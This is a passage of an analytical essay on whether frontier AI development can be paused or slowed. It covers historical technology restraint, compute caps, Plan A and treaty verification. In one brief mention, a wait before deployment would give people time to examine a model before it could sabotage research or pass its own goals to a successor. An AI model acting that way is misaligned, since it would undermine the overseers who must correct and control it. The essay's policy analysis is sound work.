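Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He says nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He wants outside testing, public reporting of serious incidents and continued liability for harm, and he would let states pass stricter laws. His proposed duties would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups but burden one about to catch up. OpenAI says it wants many companies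 to succeed, and that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones. The companies' interests are a good reason to have independent people write and enforce the rules, but they don't show that the danger is invented.

Amodei also thinks caution can help a company in ordinary competition. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer that slows down alone loses less than the race argument assumes. Zvi answers that Anthropic has to be near the front for this to work well, and that its efforts to get there push its rivals to build powerful AI faster.

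People often make both the self-interest objection and the race argument, but the two are in tension. If leading companies would profit from slowing down together, they have a reason to try, and a slowdown is more feasible than the race argument implies. They would face the same prisoner's dilemma as the members of a cartel, who all gain by keeping prices high but can each gain more by secretly undercutting the rest. Cartels often collapse for this reason. Some last for years when members can see each other's prices and punish cheating, but AI developers can't yet see each other's training runs.

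## Technologies that were halted, slowed or resisted

The argument's third premise is that nobody can stop technologies like those of the industrial revolution. People defend it by appealing to history as well as competition. In US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses often described AI's development as unavoidable, and one remark was that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal used the same belief to argue that pausing AI wasn't feasible.

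Scientists and governments have held back several technologies for decades, including some of great military value. But few of these were technologies that companies could have sold at a large profit, as they can with AI.

### How researchers looked for cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, collects cases in which people delayed a technology, decided against it or abandoned it. He has about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for Verfassungsblog, includes very different kinds of restraint. The United States gave up plans for nuclear-powered cruise missiles, partly because of the risks. In England, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because people mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than one would predict from rational self-interest,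 and often more common than people at the time expected.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition, counting a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The project found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier writing, so its list isn't a representative sample. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases as investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It lists others, such as airships and nanotechnology, as merely plausible.

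The three cases investigated in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) involved a great deal of value. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have effectively prevented even research on it. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa attributes such restraint largely to social norms, backed by regulators who are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good.

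His main doubt is whether the manufacturer would have received much of the benefit. A faster vaccine could have been worth trillions of dollars to society but very little to the company, which might have sold about as many doses anyway. In that case, the temptation it resisted was far smaller than the vaccine's value to society.

### Pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the resulting bacteria might spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type created self-copying DNA with genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) quotes Berg as later saying that university and industrial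 laboratories all observed the pause.

The pause in recombinant DNA research lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work should resume under safety rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating to airlocks and showers, and matched them to the estimated risk. It also listed a few experiments to defer, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

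Some scientists had objected to such caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who argued at an earlier meeting that precautions would delay the fight against cancer and that researchers should accept some risk. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, think the fears were greatly overstated, and the rules became looser as evidence accumulated. Asilomar is good evidence that competing researchers can pause together, but nobody had a product to sell yet, and the scientists who stopped expected to start again.

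The call not to build mirror bacteria came even earlier in the technology's development. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks, and a mirror bacterium would use the right-handed versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror life. The group thought it was at least a decade away, so their request hasn't really been tested. Researchers would also give up little by complying, because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without a living mirror cell.

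Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Many countries ban the practice, and a nonbinding 2005 United Nations declaration opposes it. Demand is also low, since people who can't conceive usually have other ways to have children.

Germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, is a harder test because some parents badly want it. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that it is illegal in 70 countries. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer calls the episode a failure of governance, partly because other researchers knew about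 the work and didn't stop it.

The breach didn't lead many others to follow, and no clinic openly offers the procedure. But the consensus against it is weakening. In 2018, the organisers of an international summit condemned clinical trials as too risky but said it was time to define a path towards them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argue that neither a moratorium nor ordinary law is likely to achieve its aims.

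Newer techniques can change a single letter of DNA, and companies want to use them on embryos. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three start-ups were considering embryo editing in 2025, though one closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. One of the founders, Cathy Tie, now runs Origin Genomics, which hopes to persuade Congress to lift the American ban, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Much of the restraint was due to the technique being dangerous. If it becomes safe, only the ethical objections will remain, and nobody knows whether they will be strong enough to prevent its use.

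### Nuclear and biological weapons

In the early 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, dozens of countries could have acquired them but only ten have, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most of which they abandoned.

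Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it, and the countries that already had them kept improving them. The spread slowed because of inspections, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, controls on nuclear material, and US promises to defend allies that did without their own bombs. Vermeer stresses that governments concentrated on physical things, such as uranium and test explosions, because they could never recover a secret once it had leaked.

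The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an early attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from this that a country won't see a plan as fair if it locks in a rival's lead. China could object to Amodei's proposal for the same reason.

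The Biological Weapons Convention now has 188 parties, but membership has not guaranteed compliance. The convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no system for verifying that its parties comply. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of it in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

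Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the Biological Weapons Convention's first 50 years. The weapons' drawbacks may explain this as much as the treaty does, since germs act slowly, can infect the attacker's own side and add little for a country with nuclear bombs. The treaty was also much better at restraining use, which is hard to hide, than development. A halt to AI would have to restrain development, because a company or army could benefit from a secret model without revealing that it had one.

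### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. No American reactor that began construction after 1978 was finished until 2023.

Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a constant fraction. Then costs started to rise. Korzekwa says safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Because utilities built fewer plants, engineers also had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. Costs rose much more gradually in France. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. In the United States, public opposition was one cause of the decline, but electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and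 utilities had cancelled many orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

Jeffrey Heninger, who investigated the three cases for AI Impacts, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that the research mostly didn't move to friendlier countries. China has an experimental molten salt reactor, but its design follows one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969. Heninger thinks most innovation in an industry occurs in one or a few cities, and that such a cluster rarely re-forms elsewhere if regulation crushes it. AI fits this argument only in part, because although American companies lead, China already has a second cluster that is probably less than a year behind.

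The US government restricted supersonic passenger flight more directly. Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over American land because of sonic booms. The ban was easy to enforce because people under the flight path would have heard any violation. It was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it.

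Poor economics, as well as the ban, limited supersonic travel. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, mainly across the Atlantic, where its sonic boom disturbed no one. Only 14 entered airline service, because the aircraft burned a great deal of fuel to carry about 100 people. If supersonic travel had been very profitable, airlines would have bought many more for ocean routes and lobbied harder against the ban.

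### Resistance that failed

Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* notes that people who consider resistance to AI hopeless often compare it to textile workers' fight against mechanical looms, a comparison the article disputes. These workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816 to protect their wages and trades. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Mechanisation continued. Both the employers and the state opposed the workers, and any mill owner who gave in would have lost business to others.

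Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines across southern England in 1830 had more success. The authorities punished them severely too, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines didn't return on the old scale. Farmers threshed in winter, when labour was cheap and plentiful, so they lost little by going back to hand work.

Rulers had the power that the Luddites lacked, and some used it against new industry:

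- Emperor Francis I of Austria banned new factories in Vienna in 1802 and later opposed steam railways, fearing that they would bring revolution.
- Tsar Nicholas I restricted new factories in Moscow in 1849. Five years later Britain and France invaded the Crimea, and Russia had no railway to supply its troops there.
- China's Qing government bought the country's first commercial railway in 1877, a year after it opened, and tore it up. China had only a few hundred kilometres of track when it lost a war to Japan in 1895.

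All three held back technology at home for years, so resistance was possible even in these cases. But they couldn't stop their neighbours from adopting it, and Russia and China suffered for it in war. These are the best historical cases for the race argument, although serfdom in Russia and weak public finances in China would have put both at a disadvantage anyway.

Japan's rulers faced less outside pressure. Maas cites a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who governed from 1603 to 1868, though other historians describe it as tight control over who could make and own guns. The restrictions lasted while Japan was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, and collapsed soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

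A more recent failure was the United States' decades of export controls on strong encryption software, which hides messages from anyone without the key. Vermeer finds that the controls probably limited its spread, but that the determined users who worried security agencies most could still get it. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Developers also built deliberately weakened encryption into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice in 2023.

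### Forgotten restraint and false restraint

These cases refute the claim that nobody can ever stop a powerful technology, since one clear exception disproves it. They can't show how likely an attempt to stop AI is to succeed. Estimating that would require a count of all the tempting technologies people tried to restrain, including the failures, and neither survey provides one.

Maas thinks we underestimate how often technologies have been held back, because weapons that were never built are much less well known than weapons that were used. He gives the example of the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People also tend to assume that a project a government abandoned would never have worked, and some decisions to stop left no public record.

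Other errors make restraint seem more common than it is. An army would have had little use for Teller's bomb, since much smaller ones can destroy any city. Heninger lists cloning the most effective soldiers among technologies that nobody has pursued, but the clones would take about 18 years to become old enough to serve. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to people seeing petrol cars as more masculine, although the electric cars' short range must have mattered too. We can learn little about halting AI from technologies that few people wanted, because AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

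Advocates can also overstate how well a restriction worked. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate on grave risks, but the Soviet Union was violating it almost from the start. The European Union imports many genetically modified crops and grows one, according to a commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, though people sometimes say that Europe stopped them.

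Heninger notes that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and several of those haven't ended. The bans on supersonic flight and germline editing would have looked more durable in 2015 than they did in 2026.

### AI on five conditions

The cases differ on five conditions that plausibly affect whether restraint holds. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Substitutes | Result |
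|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Unproven | Unclear | Few laboratories | Medium | Few | Pause held for seven months |
| Cloning and germline editing | Small so far | Little | Many laboratories | Low until birth | Embryo screening, donors | One known breach |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Unclear | None yet | Low | Chemical synthesis | Too early to tell |
| Biological weapons | None | Doubtful | Many states | Very low | Other weapons | Large secret breach |
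| Nuclear weapons | None | Very high | Dozens of states | Fairly high | Protection by allies | Spread slowed |
| Nuclear power | High | Some | Dozens of countries | Very high | Coal, gas | Stalled in some countries |
| Civil supersonic flight | Modest | Little | Few manufacturers | Very high | Slower jets | Held for over 50 years |
| Textile machinery, 1811 | High | Little | Many mill owners | High | Costlier hand work | Resistance failed |
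| Strong encryption | High | High | Many programmers | Low | Few | Controls leaked |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | Few companies | High for large training runs, low for research | Existing models, in part | Undecided |

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, but commercial value seems to matter most. Nuclear power is the only technology here that people restrained for decades despite its high commercial value, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. High military value does not always prevent restraint, since most countries have done without nuclear weapons.

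AI's commercial value is therefore a strong reason to doubt that its progress can be halted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours preparing for a halt, concedes that the short-term benefits in comparable cases were often modest, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful before its development has to stop. Heninger replies that policymakers can't know whether AI will deliver what its makers promise, and that hype surrounded earlier technologies too. That reply is weaker now that AI companies' revenue has reached tens of billions of dollars.

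A government could stop frontier AI more easily than encryption in one respect, because far fewer actors can build it. Thousands of programmers could write encryption software, but only a few companies can train frontier models, and those companies depend on even fewer suppliers of advanced chips.

Some parts of AI development are easier to see than others. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But Korzekwa points out that an inspector could struggle to tell whether it is training a new model or updating a search engine, whereas nobody could mistake a nuclear power plant under construction. To address this, *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes moving all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Research into better methods would still be much harder to see.

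*Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that most people would hardly notice a ban on developing better AI models. This is plausible for ordinary users, since existing models are a partial substitute for better ones. But an army that expects its enemy to have a better model can't make do with an existing one, so its government would want proof that the enemy had stopped development too.

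AI most resembles nuclear technology, which also has civilian and military uses and depends on scarce equipment that inspectors can track. Governments allowed many countries to run reactors while restricting uranium enrichment, much as a halt would let people use existing AI models while restricting the training of new ones. But AI is closer to the textile machines in its profitability, and a finished model spreads as easily as encryption software. Vermeer thinks the nuclear approach could suit AI if dangerous systems continue to need substantial resources and physical equipment that governments can control. If developers learn to build such systems cheaply on ordinary computers, encryption becomes the better comparison.

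Even limiting AI as successfully as nuclear weapons might not be enough. Korzekwa notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount in use, so two power plants were about twice as worrying as one. Limiting nuclear weapons to ten countries was therefore an achievement. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a halt that ten developers ignored would have failed, although a slowdown that most developers observed could still provide more time.

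## What a halt or a speed limit would require

Most proposals for slowing AI would control compute, much as governments controlled uranium to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Anyone can copy a method or a data set in seconds, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can make these chips, and they are hard to hide in large numbers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses large training runs as a stand-in for dangerous AI. Banning dangerous AI directly would be simpler in principle, but the paper sets that option aside for now because people don't understand the dangers well enough to define what the ban would cover.

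### The supply chain for AI chips

An AI chip passes through four main steps before it can train a model:

1. **Lithography.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each costs around $200 million.
2. **Manufacturing.** TSMC uses these machines in Taiwan to make most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's.
3. **Memory and packaging.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory, and TSMC does much of the work of joining it to the processors.
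4. **Data centres.** A few large companies buy most of the chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in data centres large enough for countries to declare to each other. A site that draws 1 gigawatt can run roughly 700,000 chips of the H100 type.

A government with power over any of the first three steps can cut off buyers further down the supply chain, as the United States has tried to do to China with export controls. But China is building its own supply chain, and Huawei already sells AI chips made without ASML's most advanced machines. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of a plan discussed below, estimates that it would take about ten years before someone could build up compute that nobody can track.

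### A cap on training compute

The most direct design limits the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a developer may use to train one model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed this as a worldwide moratorium. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes how enforcement could grow in stages. Owners of advanced chips would first report their use to a national agency, and later also to an international one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Eventually the chips would send this information directly, and the international agency could lower the cap as training methods improved.

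*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, 20 times the limit, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, four times the limit.

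The draft also bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they need about five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in a month, so without the limit on unmonitored clusters, a mid-sized company could break the cap in secret.

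The main weakness of a cap on compute is that algorithms keep improving. Suppose total compute stops growing but algorithms still improve threefold a year. Effective compute then grows threefold a year instead of fifteenfold. Since the pace of progress is roughly proportional to the logarithm of this annual growth factor, progress continues at about 41% of its former pace.

| Compute, per year | Methods, per year | Effective compute, per year | Pace | Years to multiply effective compute by 1,000 |
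|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 100% | 2.6 |
| Frozen | 3x | 3x | 41% | 6.3 |
| Frozen | 1.73x | 1.73x | 20% | 12.6 |
| Frozen | No improvement | 1x | 0% | Never |

The third row assumes that scarce compute halves the pace of research. The last row follows from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, in which better methods depend on ever more compute for experiments. A cap on single training runs is milder than any of these freezes, because companies could use the chips freed from giant runs for thousands of smaller experiments. Research would then slow mainly where ideas can only be tested at full scale. AI systems that do research could speed it up again. A compute cap alone would therefore slow progress, and would halt it only under the most pessimistic view of research without new chips.

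A fixed cap also becomes easier to evade as training methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. The MIRI draft would not require permission for that run, and 16 unmonitored H100s could finish it in 18 days. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but Scher and colleagues point out that this would eventually require monitoring ordinary people's computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Because a single discovery could bring this about sooner, their draft restricts research as well as training. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress.

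### Rules on how companies divide their compute

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) look for measures the United States could take by itself. They think the government could already require companies to slow down, with essentially no further preparation. The simplest measure is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies use all their compute to run models for customers.

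After that, companies could resume training if they used at least, for example, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, and published nearly all the code and results of that research. That would leave at most 5% for private work on capability. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares. They wouldn't have to decide whether an experiment was about safety or capability, because a company gains little from an advance its rivals can read about.

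If a company now spends half its compute on improving its models, the rule would cut that share tenfold, to 5%, which equals about 17 months of growth at the recent rate of 5 times a year. But that 5% would grow with the company's total compute, so the old pace would return after the initial setback. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure capability with private tests and an index such as the ECI, and adjust the minimums.

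They argue that American limits would slow China too. Chinese companies could train their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) or steal American methods, but those models would be weaker and the methods worse. Publishing the work done with a quarter of American compute would have the opposite effect, since foreign developers could read it as easily as domestic ones.

### Checkpoints triggered by capability

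Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so other proposals measure what a model can do. Amodei prefers this to a compute cap. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds. The agency would block developers from training or deploying models that pass those thresholds unless safety improves to match. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. He doesn't propose specific thresholds.

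The Institute for Progress suggests a narrower checkpoint for the automation of AI research. Regulators would first specify which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed the threshold would have an incentive to move staff and compute to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models.

Both versions depend on tests that detect a danger in time. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so a developer could overshoot the threshold in a single training run. A government would then have to control the use of the finished model, which is much more intrusive than preventing its training. METR's repeated difficulty in measuring the newest models supports their objection.

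Companies could also comply with the wording of the rules without serving their purpose. Zvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that an unwilling developer couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions.

Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly rather than capability. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the law might, for example, require it to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient method. However, a company that stayed just under that limit could still have an 11% chance of causing such a catastrophe within a year. The estimates would also rest on judgment, which the group concedes would give an incompetent or malicious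 government more room to do harm.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. The first checkpoint would be whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

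OpenAI's main suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity has the advantage of being continuous, whereas most tests saturate. But language models have for years been better than people at predicting the next word, so perplexity alone can't show how far a model is ahead of people in ways that matter for control.

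OpenAI's proposal also has practical problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code, which outsiders can't check. It also hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The plan relies on agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law. A regulator could adopt the principle, but it won't be a working limit until OpenAI fills these gaps.

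### A wait before a model may help build the next

Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models. The company could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* contrasts this proposal with the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying on itself. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of perhaps nine months.

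The rule would have little effect at today's pace but a large effect in a runaway. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next. Without a wait, the intervals are 180, 90, 45 and 22.5 days, so four generations appear within a year and later ones follow within days. If the company had to wait 90 days before starting on each successor, the second generation would appear on day 360 and the third on day 495. In practice the company would keep working with older models during the wait, so the delay would be shorter, but no new model could immediately speed up work on its successor.

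When progress is steady, a wait mostly means that researchers use slightly older tools. If time horizons double every four months, the newest model's time horizon is 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as that of a model 60 to 90 days old, and almost five times as long as that of a model nine months old. A longer wait also gives people more time to examine a model before it can sabotage research or pass on its own goals to its successor, which is one of Lifland's reasons for a nine-month wait.

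An enforcer would have to know when training finished and how the company was using the model. The end of training is easy to record. To check how the model was used, the enforcer would have to go through a huge number of interactions and decide which count as safety research, which is already a problem with Anthropic's 14-day rule. The wait also doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger improvements.

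### An international halt and Plan A

A country that paused alone would soon lose its lead, and Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the United States and China paused together, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore aims for worldwide membership. The United States and China would run it through an executive council, which other countries could join later.

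The halt would last until AI alignment had a years-long record of solved problems, and possibly until governments had dealt with risks such as mass unemployment. That could take decades. Companies could keep using existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and member countries could then take stronger measures to disrupt its work.

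The agreement could fail if a state ran a secret project or a member openly left. Since it lets countries keep their chips, a country that left could start training at once. Destroying the chips and the factories would delay this by a decade or more, but would require countries to give up much more. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their design would be sufficient if countries adopted it immediately. They also warned that limits on training would no longer be enough once a model could automate much of AI research, because the danger would then come from running it. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models are closer to that point now than they were in November 2025.

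Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a less drastic scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country regulates its own companies and lets the other verify the results. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* describes rapid growth in the early 2030s, then a pause in the mid-2030s to work on alignment, when models are as capable as human geniuses.

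The deal relies partly on what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country puts its newest data centres where the other could reach them, so a country that cheated would risk losing the chips it needed to benefit from cheating. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, stress that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the deal. A Semafor reporter, in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The plan shows how two rivals could keep such a deal but gives much less reason to think they would make one.

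### How countries could check each other

When Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, it said that companies would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American. The problem is harder between countries, because each will suspect the other of hiding something.

Inspectors would first exclude equipment that can't support a large training run, such as personal computers, and then check how owners use the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes many of the methods in the table. The readiness ratings are rough judgments.

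| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and suppliers' records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Feasible now if the law requires disclosure | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Satellite and infrared images, electricity use | Large sites that draw a lot of power and give off heat | Works now | Small sites, or sites inside other heavy industry |
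| Inspections, cameras and checks of building plans | Whether declared chips are in place, and whether a site has hidden rooms | Works now if countries grant access | Sites that nobody has declared or suspected |
| Interviews and reports by insiders | Secret projects and banned research | Works now, but informants need protection | Projects in countries that punish informants |
| Devices that report how chips are used | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Needs development | Tampering |

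Each method covers some of the gaps in the others. A hidden data centre might not appear in a sales register, for example, but its transformers and cooling equipment could show up in suppliers' records. Inspectors could also check whether declared uses are plausible. An inspection would be justified if an AI company claimed to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

Checking what a chip is doing is the least developed method. Scher and colleagues say remote checks are at an early stage, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. The AI Futures Project expects verification technology that doesn't depend on trust to take one to two years to develop. The cost seems manageable. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first round of hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new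 data centre.

Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the untracked 1.5% is equivalent to 300,000. A covert project that gathered 20,000 of those could exceed the MIRI cap in a day and a half and repeat GPT-4's training run in a month. Rodriguez and Cox say that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This is plausible under Plan A, where legal projects keep advancing with hundreds of times more chips. Under a full halt, legal projects stop advancing, so even a slow covert project would eventually pass them. A halt therefore needs much stricter verification than a slowdown does. Scher and colleagues recognise this, insisting that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

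Training spread over many small sites would be even harder to find, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says developers are increasingly successful at it. Satellites can't see a project that occupies a few ordinary rooms in each of a hundred buildings, although the sites have to exchange enormous amounts of data, which wastes some compute and leaves traces on the network. If 1,000 groups of 16 H100s worked together with no loss of efficiency, they could reach 10^24 operations in about two days, yet each group alone would be legal under the MIRI draft. An enforcer would have to detect them through chip sales, network traffic or an informant.

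Banned research would leave the fewest physical traces. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors could also require that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had continued the banned research. These measures might detect a large programme, but probably not three people with a good idea, who could keep it to themselves until the halt ended or sell it to a country outside the agreement.

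### What enforcement would cost

The biggest drawback of a halt would be that people lose some of AI's benefits or receive them later. Fist and Khan mention new cures and abundant robotic labour. Supporters of a halt reply that existing models would stay available, and the Semafor reporter thinks they could drive years of innovation even if frontier development stopped. Access to existing models would reduce the loss but not remove it, because some cures may need better models.

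The dispute over a halt depends on how much it would lower the risk of human extinction. As a rough calculation, suppose better AI would save 10 million lives a year and a halt delayed it by three years, so that 30 million lives were lost. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, the halt would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Scher and colleagues start from a 10% risk, which clearly favors a halt. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand, or that a halt would hardly lower it, should oppose one.

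Critics also fear that enforcement would concentrate power. An agency that can inspect every data centre and approve every large training run could favour friendly companies or spy on their rivals, and the MIRI draft would give the United States and China most of the authority. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it may leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Fist and Khan describe an early form of this problem, in which AI companies already use their best models internally for weeks or months before the public can. Scher and colleagues' argument works only if the agreement prevents superintelligence. If it fails, the world could end up with both the enforcement powers and a small group in control of superintelligence. Plan A reduces the danger by keeping regulation national and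 research public.

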